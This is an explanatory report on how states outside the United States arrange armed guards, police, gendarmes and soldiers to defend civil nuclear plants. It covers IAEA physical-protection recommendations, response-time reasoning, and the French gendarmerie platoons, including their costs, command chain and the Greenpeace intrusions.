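# Armed, police and military response forces at civil nuclear plants outside the United States

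## Guards, response forces and what they protect

Civil nuclear plants hold large amounts of radioactive material, so any state that hosts them has to decide who would stop an armed attack. In some countries, the company that runs the plant employs its own armed staff. Others rely on police, soldiers or gendarmes, who are police with military status. Some of these forces are at the plant day and night, and others drive in from elsewhere after an alarm.

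Most of the shared vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that publishes non-binding security guidance for its member states. Each state remains wholly responsible for protecting its own nuclear sites.

### Theft and sabotage

The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), a guide for governments and plant operators, identifies the two main dangers as theft of material to build a nuclear weapon and sabotage of a site that releases radiation. At an ordinary power reactor, sabotage is a much larger worry than theft because of the fuel.

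Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safety and security terms defines uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "high enriched". A bomb-maker would not need to enrich this uranium further. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and Canada's run on natural uranium. Thieves who stole fresh fuel of this kind would still need an enrichment plant before they could make a bomb from it.

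The agency follows the same logic when it ranks materials by how attractive they are to a thief. Category I, which requires the strongest protection, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Fresh uranium fuel enriched below 10 percent is never placed above Category III, however much of it a site holds. Spent fuel is in Category II, which is higher, because it contains plutonium formed inside the reactor. But spent fuel is radioactive enough to give an unshielded person a fatal dose, and a thief would have to separate the plutonium chemically before using it. Some power reactors burn fresh fuel that already contains plutonium, and theft is a more serious concern there.

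The IAEA glossary defines sabotage as a deliberate act against a nuclear site or nuclear material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. An attack that only stopped a plant from selling electricity would not count, and the agency leaves each state to decide whether to guard against such losses.

Attackers can cause a release of radioactive material in two ways. In what the IAEA calls direct sabotage, they bring the energy with them, for example as explosives that scatter the material. Indirect sabotage uses energy already in the fuel. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel after the chain reaction stops, and cooling systems have to carry that heat away. If attackers disable the cooling and nobody restores it in time, the fuel can overheat and release radioactive material without the attackers ever touching it.

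A response force can still prevent a theft after the thief has reached the material, provided it stops the thief before the material leaves the site. A saboteur doesn't need to take anything away, so the force has to act before the damage is done. Sealing the perimeter afterwards only helps to catch the culprit.

### Who does what at a plant

The *operator* is the company or public body that holds the licence to run the site. A draft IAEA security glossary (2020) defines a *vital area* as a part of the plant holding equipment, systems or material whose sabotage could lead to "high radiological consequences". A vital area lies inside a fenced protected area, which lies inside a wider zone with controlled entry. Each state sets its own threshold for "high", so the same room could in principle count as vital in one country but not in another.

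The *design basis threat* is the state's description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. It can cover their numbers, weapons, explosives and skills, and whether they have inside help. These hypothetical attackers determine how large the defence must be. A force that could handle four people with pistols might lose to a dozen with explosives. If the operator designs its own defences, the state must share some secret information with it, even if the operator is a private company.

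An *insider* is a person with authorized access who commits or assists theft or sabotage. The IAEA uses the word more broadly, for anyone whose access would allow them to do so, whether or not they intend to. Managers, contractors, inspectors and even some visitors can qualify. Insiders concern security planners because they can walk past many of the barriers. They can also spread a theft or sabotage over weeks in small steps, none of which looks like an attack, and armed responders can do little until somebody notices.

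Two groups deal with intruders. A *guard* patrols, controls entry, escorts people, watches the alarms and responds first. Guards may or may not be armed. A *response force* consists of armed, trained people, on or off the site, whose job is to stop theft or sabotage.

Suppose a sensor on the perimeter fence trips. A guard in the alarm station checks the camera. If a deer set off the sensor, the guard resets it. If the camera shows several people with rifles cutting the wire, the guard raises the alarm and reports their number, weapons and direction. The response force must then reach the right building and stop them before they finish their attack, by force if necessary.

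The difference helps explain why environmental activists who have occasionally got into French nuclear plants have stayed at large for several minutes, which has drawn criticism. Boisserie (2014), in *Sécurités, Gendarmerie nationale*, a budget report for the National Assembly's defence committee, answered that the gendarmes at the plants treat every intrusion as a possible terrorist attack. They first gather around the plant's vital points and pursue the intruders only after ruling out a threat to those points. This will seem slow to someone who expects them to behave like guards, but it is what they trained to do as a response force.

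"Guard" and "response force" describe jobs, and one person can do both. Where the law allows it, an operator may employ armed staff who check passes and would also fight off an attack.

### Why national law decides who may fight

The IAEA does not recommend who should supply the response force, but whoever does must be able to defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat. The agency attributes the differences between countries mainly to their laws on using force and arresting suspects.

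These laws matter because responders need the right to carry weapons that match the attackers' weapons, a right many countries deny to private employees. They also need some power to detain people who surrender. Deadly force is the hardest issue because legal systems commonly let a private person shoot only to protect life from immediate danger. A man running towards a pump room with a bag of tools does not obviously present such a danger, even if the damage he intends could harm thousands of people, so a company guard who hesitates to shoot him may be reading the law correctly.

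A legislature can give special powers to company guards at nuclear sites, or it can assign the guarding to people who already have those powers. Assigning it to police or gendarmes is fairly simple. Soldiers have the weapons and training, but in many countries they lack ordinary police powers at home, which is one reason to pair them with police.

Under the principles the IAEA applies, the licence holder has prime responsibility for protecting the site. But where the armed force belongs to the state, the operator is responsible for the fences, alarms and guards without employing the armed responders on whom the outcome finally depends. The IAEA therefore wants states to record clear lines of responsibility, especially where the armed response is separate from the operator. It also wants guards and responders to practise together regularly.

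Differences between reactors explain little of the variation in response forces. France and Belgium both use pressurized water reactors. In 2014, according to Boisserie, the French plant at Chooz, a few kilometres from the Belgian border, had a resident platoon of gendarmes trained for counter-terrorism, while Belgian plants had no real response capability of their own on site.

### The main arrangements

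Four arrangements put armed people at the plant itself.

| Arrangement | Country | Who employs the armed responders |
|---|---|---|
| Armed guards employed by the operator | Canada | The company or body licensed to run the site |
| A dedicated police force | United Kingdom | The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), a force for civil nuclear sites |
| Gendarmes posted to the plant | France | The national gendarmerie, which stations a specialized protection platoon (PSPG) at each nuclear power plant |
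| Soldiers supporting police | Belgium | The armed forces, alongside the Federal Police |

The fifth option is to keep no armed response force at the plant and rely on one from outside. Boisserie gave Belgium and Switzerland as examples in 2014, but the Belgian arrangement has since changed. This option saves the cost of a permanent garrison, but the plant's walls, doors and locks must delay attackers until the responders arrive.

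Real systems are more mixed than the table shows. Operators with their own armed staff may still need local or national police in a severe attack, and the IAEA advises them to put the terms of that help in writing beforehand. In France, the platoons are also only the first layer of response, backed by the gendarmerie's national intervention unit. Arrangements can also differ within a country. The French platoons protect the sites of the electricity company EDF, but when Boisserie wrote, the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the fuel company Areva used their own local security teams, with support from RAID, an elite unit of the national police.

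### What stays secret

Secrecy limits how well these forces can be compared from public sources. The IAEA advises states to protect their threat assessments, design basis threats and lists of targets inside each plant as sensitive information. France classifies both the directive that describes the threat and the protocol that governs how the gendarmes would operate. The government did not publish the prime minister's order approving the directive in the official gazette. Boisserie had access to some sensitive material while preparing his report but left it out.

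Staffing figures are only partly public. Boisserie put the whole unit at each French site at roughly forty to fifty gendarmes, depending on the site's size and number of reactors. These gendarmes also have to cover nights, weekends, leave and training, and he did not disclose how many would be ready to fight at a given hour. Total strength is a poor guide to that number, especially when comparing countries that organize their shifts differently or when only one of them counts outside reinforcements.

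The most useful evidence would be the results of force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat the site's real defenders. States have a reason to withhold these results, since an account of how the defenders lost would show a real attacker the site's weaknesses. Boisserie reported that French officials hold a national protection exercise every 12 to 18 months, but he gave no results. He also wrote that a team of IAEA reviewers had endorsed the French model after visiting the Gravelines plant in 2011, without including the team's findings.

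Even published exercise scores would be hard to compare between countries. A force that wins six exercises out of ten might be better than one that wins nine, if it faced more mock attackers or heavier weapons. Comparing the two fairly would require knowing both countries' design basis threats, which are among the secrets that states guard most closely.

Much else is public, including the laws that give responders their powers, who employs them, who pays, often who commands, and what happened in past attacks. These facts can show that an arrangement is lawful and affordable, and roughly how fast it should work, but not that it would defeat an attack. Boisserie, who had seen more than most outsiders, still found it difficult to compare countries in detail, and blamed both secrecy and differences in national circumstances.

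## What the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), a public 57-page document, is the closest thing to a common standard for judging states' response forces, because states keep exercise results and threat descriptions secret. Specialists call it INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, after its IAEA information circular number, and it is also No. 13 in the agency's Nuclear Security Series. It covers fences, alarms, guards, armed response and testing, but sets no minimum number of armed responders and no maximum time for them to arrive.

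### How the recommendations become binding

The IAEA issued its first recommendations on physical protection in March 1972, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The agency reissued them as INFCIRC/225 in 1975 and has revised them five times since. No version binds a state by itself. When the IAEA writes that a state "should" do something, it means there is an international consensus that the measure, or an equivalent, is necessary.

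Trade agreements can make this advice binding. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written from within Australia's nuclear safeguards office, reports that all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require each party to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material they cover. The United States and Canada have agreements with similar clauses. Some agreements also let the supplier visit facilities. Under an arrangement between the United States and India, American officials may visit certain Indian reprocessing plants and see the perimeter, entry points and alarm station.

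According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for the next revision of INFCIRC/225, many states also refer to the document in their own laws and regulations. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, use it to define the protection they expect from buyers.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the treaty in this field, came into force in 1987 and originally dealt mainly with international transport. An amendment agreed in 2005 and now in force extends it to material in domestic use and storage and to the sabotage of nuclear sites. The amended convention lists twelve broad principles, and INFCIRC/225 gives practical detail on how to apply them. A government that has joined the convention must therefore protect its plants, but it can treat most of the detail as advice unless its own law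 or a supplier requires it.

### What changed in 2011

The previous version, Revision 4 of 1999, introduced the design basis threat and a separate chapter on sabotage. Everton and colleagues considered Revision 5 a smaller change. They noted that the draft did not contain the word "terrorism", even though it was the first revision since the attacks of September 11, 2001. They thought Revision 4 was already sound because a state could include terrorists or any other kind of attacker in its design basis threat.

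One change did come from thinking about terrorists. Since 1977 states had been able to move material down a category, and so protect it less, if it gave off more than 100 rad (an older unit of radiation dose) an hour, on the grounds that the radiation would deter thieves. But at that rate a person would have to stay close for several hours to absorb a dose that usually kills, so radiation alone might not stop a thief who was prepared to die. Revision 5 keeps the option but asks states to think carefully before using it if their design basis threat includes such people. Everton and colleagues thought this could be the most expensive change for some sites, since material that moves back up a category needs stronger protection.

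Revision 5 also gave much more weight to testing and was the first version to mention force-on-force exercises by name. It allowed states to base security at less sensitive sites on a general threat assessment, which takes less work than a full design basis threat.

Revision 5 and the IAEA's 2018 guide to applying it, known as 27-G, both leave the decision to arm guards to each country. Revision 5 recommends that guards and response forces be trained and equipped for their functions "in accordance with national laws and regulations". A plant with only unarmed guards can therefore follow the recommendations, as long as a response force from elsewhere can arrive in time.

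### Matching protection to consequences

The IAEA recommends a *graded approach*, in which a state provides stronger protection where a successful attack would have more serious consequences.

For sabotage, the state sets two thresholds of harm from radiation, "unacceptable" and "high". Analysts then estimate the harm from each possible target if all its radioactive contents escaped and no security or emergency measure helped. If the harm is below the "unacceptable" threshold, the operator may only need to lock up safety equipment and control access to it. Between the two thresholds, the state decides how much protection to require. Above the "high" threshold, the operator has to identify and protect vital areas. The harm from a complete release of a power reactor's core would exceed almost any threshold a state could reasonably choose, so power plants normally get the full set of measures.

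The IAEA's recommended measures against theft build up from Category III material to Category I. Category III material should be kept in a controlled area with some means of detecting intruders, but the IAEA does not expect barriers to delay them. Category II adds a fenced protected area, a permanently staffed alarm station, and round-the-clock guards and response forces. Category I material should also be kept in a hardened room inside a further inner area.

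The main recommendations on guards and response forces appear twice in the 2011 text, once for theft and once for sabotage with potentially high consequences. The numbers below are paragraph numbers.

| Recommendation | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and response forces 24 hours a day | 4.33 | 5.39 |
| Random patrols of the protected area | 4.34 | 5.40 |
| Protected, permanently staffed alarm station | 4.30 | 5.36 |
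| Backup power and tamper protection for alarms | 4.31 | 5.37 |
| Several independent voice links to the response force | 4.32 | 5.38 |
| Exercises, for example force-on-force | 4.49 (Category I, at least once a year) | 5.41 (no fixed interval) |

Patrols have to be random because attackers may watch a site for weeks and learn a fixed routine. The guide suggests they cover the whole perimeter several times per shift. Guards on patrol can also check that gates are locked and lights work, test the sensors, and stand in for a broken sensor until it is repaired.

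The IAEA pays close attention to the alarm station because it connects the sensors to the armed response force. If attackers seized the station or cut its telephone line at the start, an alert response force a kilometre away might never hear about the attack. The IAEA therefore recommends hardened walls, restricted entry and separate voice links, which should follow different physical routes so that one cut cable does not disable them all. It also wants the station's functions to continue in an emergency, for example from a backup station elsewhere on the site. The guide recommends that the station's operators be guards or members of the response force, since they have to know the plan they are activating.

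In paragraph 4.20, the IAEA recommends that the state make sure responders know the site and enough about radiation protection to work there. This is easy for a team stationed at the plant. A city police unit may enter a reactor building once a year at most, yet in an attack it would have to find one pump room in the dark without shooting the equipment that cools the fuel. Firefighters and reactor staff may need the same rooms at the same time, so the IAEA also recommends that the operator coordinate the security and emergency plans and rehearse them jointly.

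### The race between attackers and responders

Guide 27-G compares two times, both measured from when a sensor or a person first detects the attackers. One is the time the attackers need to finish. The other is the time the defenders need to assess the alarm, call the response force and get it into position. If the defenders' time is shorter, they can interrupt the attack.

Suppose attackers need 9 minutes after the first sensor trips to reach a vital area and wreck the equipment there. The guard in the alarm station takes 1 minute to work out what is happening and half a minute to pass it on. The table compares a team on site with one that has to drive in. The numbers are invented for illustration.

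| Minutes | Team on site | Team 25 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Calling the response force | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaching the right place | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| Attackers finish at | 9 | 9 |
| Result | 3.5 minutes early | 17.5 minutes late |

However skilled the distant team is, it would arrive 17.5 minutes after the damage. The operator could add barriers that delay the attackers by at least another 17.5 minutes, which would nearly triple the time they need. Otherwise, the state must station a force at the plant or much closer to it.

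Extra barriers help the defence only if attackers reach them after being detected. If attackers spend ten minutes cutting through an outer wall that has no sensors, the response force gains no time because nobody has alerted it yet. The guide therefore suggests putting sensors and barriers side by side, so that attackers reach the barrier just after they set off the alarm. In some cases, a plant could gain more time by moving its sensors outwards than by thickening its doors.

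For the same reason, a missed alarm can make the response fail even when the team and the barriers stay the same. If the first sensor in the example fails and the attackers trip the next one 4 minutes later, they need only 5 more minutes. The team on site still needs 5.5, so it arrives half a minute late.

Barriers also have to be balanced, since attackers can choose their route. A door that takes 20 minutes to break adds little if the wall next to it takes two. Barriers must be practical for staff too. The guide warns that people may find ways around security measures that make their work difficult, and a heavy door doesn't delay attackers if somebody has wedged it open.

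The model doesn't fit some attacks. An insider who works in small steps over several weeks doesn't follow a continuous path that can be timed. A *stand-off attack*, one made from a distance with a missile or a drone, may be over before anyone could reach the person who launched it. For stand-off attacks, the guide gives other measures, such as patrols outside the fence, screens that hide the target, and stronger buildings. The operator has to provide these only against the types of stand-off attack in the design basis threat.

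### Arriving in time and winning

The IAEA's guide defines two tasks that any response force must perform. *Interruption* is complete when enough suitably trained and equipped responders have reached the right place in time to stop the attackers. *Neutralization* follows, and means gaining control of the attackers or making them give up before they reach their goal.

The word "enough" matters in the definition. If it takes eight officers to stop an attack by six people with rifles, two officers who reach the pump room after 4 minutes have not interrupted it, and the last of the eight may not arrive until 10 minutes. This is one reason to distrust a response time given as a single number, which may refer only to the first patrol car.

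According to the guide, the response force needs to be superior to the attackers in numbers, equipment, training or some combination of these to win reliably. A small force could therefore make up for its size with better weapons and training. The guide does not specify how large the advantage has to be.

A plant's chance of stopping an attack depends on every stage of its defence. If sensors and guards have a 90 percent chance of recognizing an attack early enough, and responders then have an 80 percent chance of winning (these figures are also illustrative), the defence succeeds 72 percent of the time. A perfect response force would raise that only to 90 percent, because it would still fail when alerted too late.

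The choice between an operator's force and a state force affects who is responsible for each part of the defence. An operator that employs its own response force, directly or through a contractor, remains fully responsible for the force's performance. If the force belongs to the state, the defence can fail because of a decision in which the operator has no say. In the example above, if the state moved its police from 4 to 8 minutes away, the response would come half a minute too late.

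### Testing the defenders

In the simplest test, analysts draw each plausible route to a target, estimate how long each step would take, and calculate whether detection comes early enough for the responders to arrive. They can base some of these times on trials, such as timing how long people with suitable tools take to get through a fence.

This method assumes that everybody follows the plan. Experts therefore also write scenarios in which the attackers try to disrupt it by jamming the radios, recruiting an insider or sending a few people to pin down the response team at its base. Staff can talk through these scenarios around a table or run them on a computer, but the IAEA cautions that simulations can miss practical problems and cannot fully replace exercises with real people.

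A *force-on-force exercise* tests the whole chain at once, including things that analysts find hard to model, such as a guard misreading a camera image or a team going to the wrong stairwell.

Even exercises with mock attackers are imperfect evidence. Participants don't fire live ammunition, so umpires or electronic equipment have to determine who would have died. Safety rules keep people from running through parts of a working reactor. The plant still needs real protection during an exercise, which makes surprise difficult, and defenders who expect an exercise are likely to be more alert than usual. Mock attackers who are colleagues of the defenders may know the site better than any terrorist would, or may be reluctant to embarrass their friends. The guide suggests that operators consider having independent experts review tests of protection for Category I material and against sabotage with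 potentially high consequences.

The IAEA recommends exercises at least once a year only at sites that hold Category I material. Many power plants hold none, although a store of fresh fuel containing plutonium could qualify. For sabotage, the main danger at most reactors, the IAEA recommends only that tests take place "regularly" and include suitable exercises, and it gives force-on-force as an example. A state that staged a full mock attack every five years could argue that it complied.

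### Peer review

States can invite a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). A team of experts from other countries compares the host's laws and practices with the convention and the recommendations, usually visits at least one site, and reports confidentially to the host government. The reviewers who endorsed the French model after visiting Gravelines in 2011 were an IPPAS team.

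The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, counts more than 100 missions since the programme began in 1996. More than half took place after Revision 5 came out, which NTI sees as a sign of growing acceptance of peer review (*Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape*, 2026).

The missions are useful because visiting experts can see plans and alarm stations that the public cannot. They can notice, for example, that the police unit named in a contingency plan has never been inside the plant. But a government decides whether to invite them and whether to act on their advice. A visit is also better for checking arrangements than for showing whether the responders would win a fight. A favourable review is some evidence that a system is well designed, but it should not replace a demanding exercise.

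### The next revision

The IAEA is now preparing Revision 6, under the working number NST073. It began a review in 2019 and held three meetings, with more than 100 participants from over 60 states. The participants concluded that the text needed only limited changes. Under the schedule in the IAEA's 2024 plan, the drafters have until February 2027 to finish their draft, member states comment on it between July and October 2027, and the IAEA publishes the new version in the second quarter of 2029.

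The plan lists subjects that might need new text, including insiders, computer security, emerging threats, new security technology, the overlap between safety and security, and how to maintain protection during a pandemic or natural disaster. It also calls for clearer definitions and some clarification of the sabotage thresholds. None of the items concerns who should supply the response force, how strong it should be, or how often it should face a mock attack. Under the plan, the drafters are to keep the existing structure and level of detail, and to leave the text unchanged wherever the new material could go in a more detailed guide.

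NTI, which drew on Lackner's paper for its proposals, wants more than this. Its most concrete request is for a new paragraph asking states to set up programmes against insider threats, nationally or at each site, with written procedures and regular reviews. NTI thinks Revision 5 treats the subject too briefly, and observes that nearly every known case of nuclear theft or sabotage with available details involved at least one insider. More than 30 countries had already endorsed a similar commitment during the Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of world leaders held between 2010 and 2016.

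NTI also wants more attention paid to security culture, meaning the habits and attitudes of staff. One of its examples is a guard at an American nuclear site in Nevada who reported in 2017 that she had suffered sexual harassment, an assault during training and reprisals for speaking out. NTI argues that guards who attack one another cannot trust each other enough to defend a site together. Counting rifles and vehicles would not reveal this weakness, and a scheduled exercise might not either.

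NTI is also concerned that the recommendations assume non-state attackers. Since 2011, armed forces have threatened and struck nuclear sites, and cheap drones can fly over fences. NTI concedes that attacks by states fall outside the IAEA's traditional remit in this field. A plant in a war zone still needs working alarms, rested staff and a plan for replacing guards who cannot get to work, even though a platoon of guards cannot reasonably be expected to hold off an army.

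### How specific should the text be?

NTI thinks the new version should be specific enough for regulators, operators and peer reviewers to interpret it the same way. Otherwise, it warns, the text could seem "aspirational rather than practical". But it wants to leave technical methods and procedures to the lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster and adapt to different countries.

Everton and colleagues had pointed out that supply agreements refer to INFCIRC/225 and not to the documents below it, so moving detail into those guides would leave a state that sells uranium with a vaguer standard to hold its customers to. This was one reason for keeping so much detail in Revision 5, even though this made it an awkward fit with the rest of the Nuclear Security Series.

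There is a strong case that the present text is too general on armed response, because each state measures its responders against its own design basis threat. A government that assumed weak attackers could need only a couple of patrol cars, while a neighbour that assumed strong ones might need a garrison to meet the same recommendation.

Fixed numbers would not solve this. A rule that responders must arrive within ten minutes would be too strict for a plant whose barriers hold for half an hour and useless for one where attackers need only nine minutes. No single minimum headcount would suit every plant either, because a compact site with one reactor needs fewer people than a large one with six. Requiring operators to employ armed staff would conflict with the law in some countries, and requiring them to use soldiers would be unacceptable in others. National flexibility seems right on these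 points.

The case for leaving decisions to each state is weaker for testing, because how often a plant faces a realistic mock attack does not depend on a country's gun laws or on how far away the barracks are. The IAEA could recommend a yearly force-on-force exercise at every power plant without telling any government whom to employ, and it could suggest that IPPAS teams see the results in confidence. The exercises would cost money and take up police or army time, and states would still choose how strong to make the mock attackers. But the recommendation would address the largest gap in the present text, which is that a government can follow it for years without finding out whether its response force would defeat an attack.

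## France: gendarmes stationed at the plants and paid for by the operator

France stations a platoon of gendarmes at each of its nuclear power plants, so the first armed responders are only minutes from the equipment they have to defend. EDF, the electricity company that runs the plants, reimburses the state for the full cost of the platoons.

### From surveillance to counter-terrorism

The gendarmerie first set up special units for nuclear plants in 1980. They were a variant of its surveillance and intervention platoons, which patrol an area and back up local gendarmes. From 2009 it replaced these nuclear units with specialized protection platoons (PSPGs), which train to fight terrorists.

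Pompili (2018), in the parliamentary inquiry report *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires*, traced the change to Greenpeace intrusions in 2007 that exposed weaknesses at nuclear sites. Pascal Bolot, a senior official in the prime minister's security secretariat, told the inquiry in April 2018 that the platoons grew out of concern about attacks by commandos (hearing transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires*, 2018). The two accounts are compatible, since seeing protesters get in would have made anyone wonder what an armed group could do.

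The gendarmerie created eight platoons in 2009, eight in 2010 and two in 2011. Two more became operational on January 1, 2013, bringing the total to 20, one for each of the 19 power plants and one for Creys-Malville, a closed reactor that EDF is dismantling.

The platoons have also grown. In May 2012 the interior ministry, replying to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 86075*, counted 38 gendarmes in each, which would make 760 across twenty platoons. The gendarmerie added 122 people in 2013, which accounts for the total of 882 that Boisserie reported, or about 44 a site. By 2018 Pompili put the total at 1,024, about 51 a site. Her figures appear to be the latest official ones. The Gendarmerie nationale's *Défendre la Nation* (2025), a collection of key statistics, still includes the PSPGs in the force's intervention chain but gives no headcount.

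A separate ministerial order created each platoon. The order for Chooz, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées as *Arrêté portant création du peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie* (2009), confirms that the platoon's members can use their powers as judicial police. They can therefore arrest attackers as well as fight them, and help investigate the crime. This avoids the legal difficulties private guards face in many countries.

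### The contract with EDF

EDF and the gendarmerie revised their agreement in November 2013. An administrative and financial contract covers who pays and how the two sides work together, while a classified protocol covers how the gendarmes would fight. EDF does not pay a flat fee. It repays what the gendarmerie actually spends, including pension contributions and the subsidies that go to local authorities for building the gendarmes' barracks. Boisserie gave this breakdown for 2013:

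| Item | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Pay and pension contributions | 57.1 |
| Running costs | 9.9 |
| Equipment | 3.8 |
| Subsidies for barracks | 3.9 |
| Total | 74.7 |

By 2018 the annual cost had reached 88 million euros, according to Pompili, or 4.4 million a site on average. The total had risen by about 18 percent and the number of gendarmes by 16 percent, so the cost per gendarme had hardly changed.

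This arrangement lets the state strengthen the platoons without drawing on its own budget, and makes the business that creates the need pay for them. Pompili thought it wrong for taxpayers to fund a security service used mainly by companies in a competitive market, and she cited the platoons as the model to follow.

EDF has to buy fences, walls and locks itself, because the contract does not cover them. In 2014 Boisserie reported that the necessary improvements were estimated to cost 500 to 800 million euros and that EDF had been putting them off. The company argued that the courts punished intruders too lightly for the spending to be worth the money. Boisserie partly sympathised but wanted the state and EDF to stop waiting for each other to act.

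EDF's argument was weak because the barriers exist mainly to delay terrorists. Heavier sentences might discourage protesters but, as Boisserie himself accepted, not terrorists. While EDF waited, the gendarmes had less time to reach their positions than they could have had. By 2018 the operators were carrying out a 700-million-euro programme of improvements.

### Who gives the orders

A platoon belongs to the gendarmerie of its department (the French administrative district), but on an ordinary day the plant director has functional authority over its work. The platoon's commander advises the director on security and deals daily with EDF's head of site protection and with the private company that supplies guards.

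In an attack, command passes to the state. Boisserie described the sequence:

1. The platoon immediately alerts the GIGN, the gendarmerie's national intervention unit. The department's gendarmerie or the national call centre can also do so.
2. The prefect, who represents the government in the department, has overall authority. Under the prefect, the departmental gendarmerie commander directs all gendarmerie units in and around the plant.
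3. The platoon goes into action inside the plant, under the GIGN's tactical control. Its task is to neutralize the attackers or at least pin them down.
4. Other gendarmerie units reinforce it. Any that enter the plant come under the platoon commander.
5. If the attack is large, the GIGN sends its own teams, using military helicopters on permanent alert if it needs them. When it arrives, it takes command of every force inside the plant.

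The plan depends on the platoon reaching the cooling pumps before the attackers do. Pinning the attackers down until the GIGN arrived would be enough if they were still outside the vital area, but once at the pumps, they could wreck the pumps even while surrounded.

The handover in the last step is also risky, because a new commander would take over a fight in progress, in an industrial building, from people who may have taken casualties. The gendarmerie tries to make the handover easier by giving its units common procedures and compatible equipment and training them together. Boisserie thought this was an advantage over countries that had not integrated their on-site counter-terrorist force with its reinforcements.

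### Training and exercises

After basic gendarmerie training, the members of a new platoon take a course in specialized intervention together. GIGN instructors teach it at the plant where the platoon will serve and return every two years to give a refresher. The gendarmes also learn to work amid radioactive, chemical or biological contamination, and EDF teaches them about radiation protection and industrial hazards. Some go on to specialize as marksmen, boat pilots or explosives experts. Others learn to bring people, such as protesters, down safely from cranes and rooftops.

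The gendarmerie also studies attacks on energy sites abroad. By 2014 these included attacks on a hydroelectric plant in the Russian Caucasus in 2010 and, in 2013, on the In Amenas gas site in Algeria, a power station in Peshawar and a uranium works in Niger. According to Boisserie, the attackers had planned carefully, knew their targets well and had allowed for having to wear down the defenders. Each attack involved between one and forty people, with heavy weapons and explosives.

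The GIGN regularly runs drills at the plants, some of them in simulated contamination. Its "major" exercises test the gendarmerie's whole chain of response. It also evaluates every platoon periodically. The platoons get demanding training, but the unit that evaluates them also provided that training and approved their equipment.

As a second check, the energy ministry's security staff organize a national protection exercise every 12 to 18 months. Régine Engström, the ministry official responsible, told the 2018 inquiry that her staff send recommendations to the operators afterwards and follow them up. But if each exercise involved a single site and the organizers rotated through all 20, each site would have an exercise only once every 20 to 30 years.

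France also invited the IAEA's peer reviewers back after their November 2011 visit to Gravelines. Nine experts carried out the second mission, which the president had requested, from March 12 to 22, 2018. Pompili quoted Engström as saying that it found the French system "well established and robust". That is encouraging, but the summary comes from one of the officials whose work the team had reviewed.

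### Why the gendarmes go to the targets first

As Boisserie explained, the platoons secure a plant's vital points before they chase anyone. Claire Landais, who had become head of the prime minister's security secretariat a month earlier, defended this approach at the same hearing as Bolot. She said the real targets lie deep inside the vital area and the gendarmes go to those targets rather than to the attackers.

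Pompili compared this with two other ways of defending a plant. Germany had adopted what she called the bunker model, in which very strong walls and doors protect the reactor, so armed interception in the first half hour matters little. China, Russia and the United States follow a castle model. At least two watchtowers cover every part of the protected area, and guards can open fire as soon as they detect an intruder, which risks killing people who meant no harm.

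France, like several other European countries, relies on *defence in depth*, meaning successive layers of protection. Barriers in a series of zones delay attackers while sensors detect them and gendarmes take up positions around the targets. According to Pompili's report, France chose this approach because a clever attacker can eventually get past any fixed barrier, whereas a force of people can adapt.

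Landais told the Assemblée nationale hearing that the first fence was there to slow intruders down and make them use up some of their equipment, not to detect them, and that the second fence carried the sensors. This is a weakness, because sensors on the first fence would alert the gendarmes sooner. The operators appear to have accepted this, since Pompili reported that all perimeter fences should be in the process of getting detection systems.

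### What the Greenpeace intrusions showed

Between 2003 and October 2014, activists got into French nuclear plants eleven times and failed to get in three times. In 2011 a group of 42 entered the site of the new reactor at Flamanville. The same year, between 40 and 60 people took part in simultaneous intrusions at four EDF plants and at Cadarache, a research centre of the atomic energy commission (CEA).

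Boisserie described three later cases in detail:

- On May 2, 2012, a man flew a powered paraglider over the Bugey plant, dropped a smoke flare on the roof of a reactor and landed inside. Gendarmes arrested him at once.
- At 5:02 a.m. on July 15, 2013, 29 activists of eight nationalities got through the barriers at Tricastin to hang banners. Some meant to attach themselves to a travelling crane. Gendarmes arrested them all inside the site.
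- At about 5:45 a.m. on March 18, 2014, 55 activists entered Fessenheim. Thirteen climbed onto roofs, including that of a reactor building, and some of them blocked the hatches on the ladders. It took 290 gendarmes to deal with the operation.

The intrusions continued in 2017. In October that year activists let off fireworks inside the Cattenom plant, and in November another group entered Cruas.

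Greenpeace saw the intrusions as proof that the plants were vulnerable. The gendarmerie replied that it had built the platoons to stop terrorists, and that protesters who hung banners near a fence had not come close to defeating these units. Landais likewise told the Assemblée nationale hearing that activists who got past the first two fences were not representative of the real threat.

Both sides are partly right. The activists showed that a large group could reach a plant unnoticed and get well inside it. Several defence and security officials told the 2018 inquiry that Greenpeace telephoned only once its members were on site, contradicting suggestions that operators had relaxed their security after an advance call. The intrusions were therefore a fair test of the barriers and sensors, which performed poorly.

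The activists did not test the gendarmes' ability to fight, because they neither shot at them nor tried to blow open a door to the vital area. An activist got onto a roof, but none reached the cooling pumps, where the gendarmes would have been waiting. Neither fact shows whether the gendarmes could have kept an armed group from the pumps.

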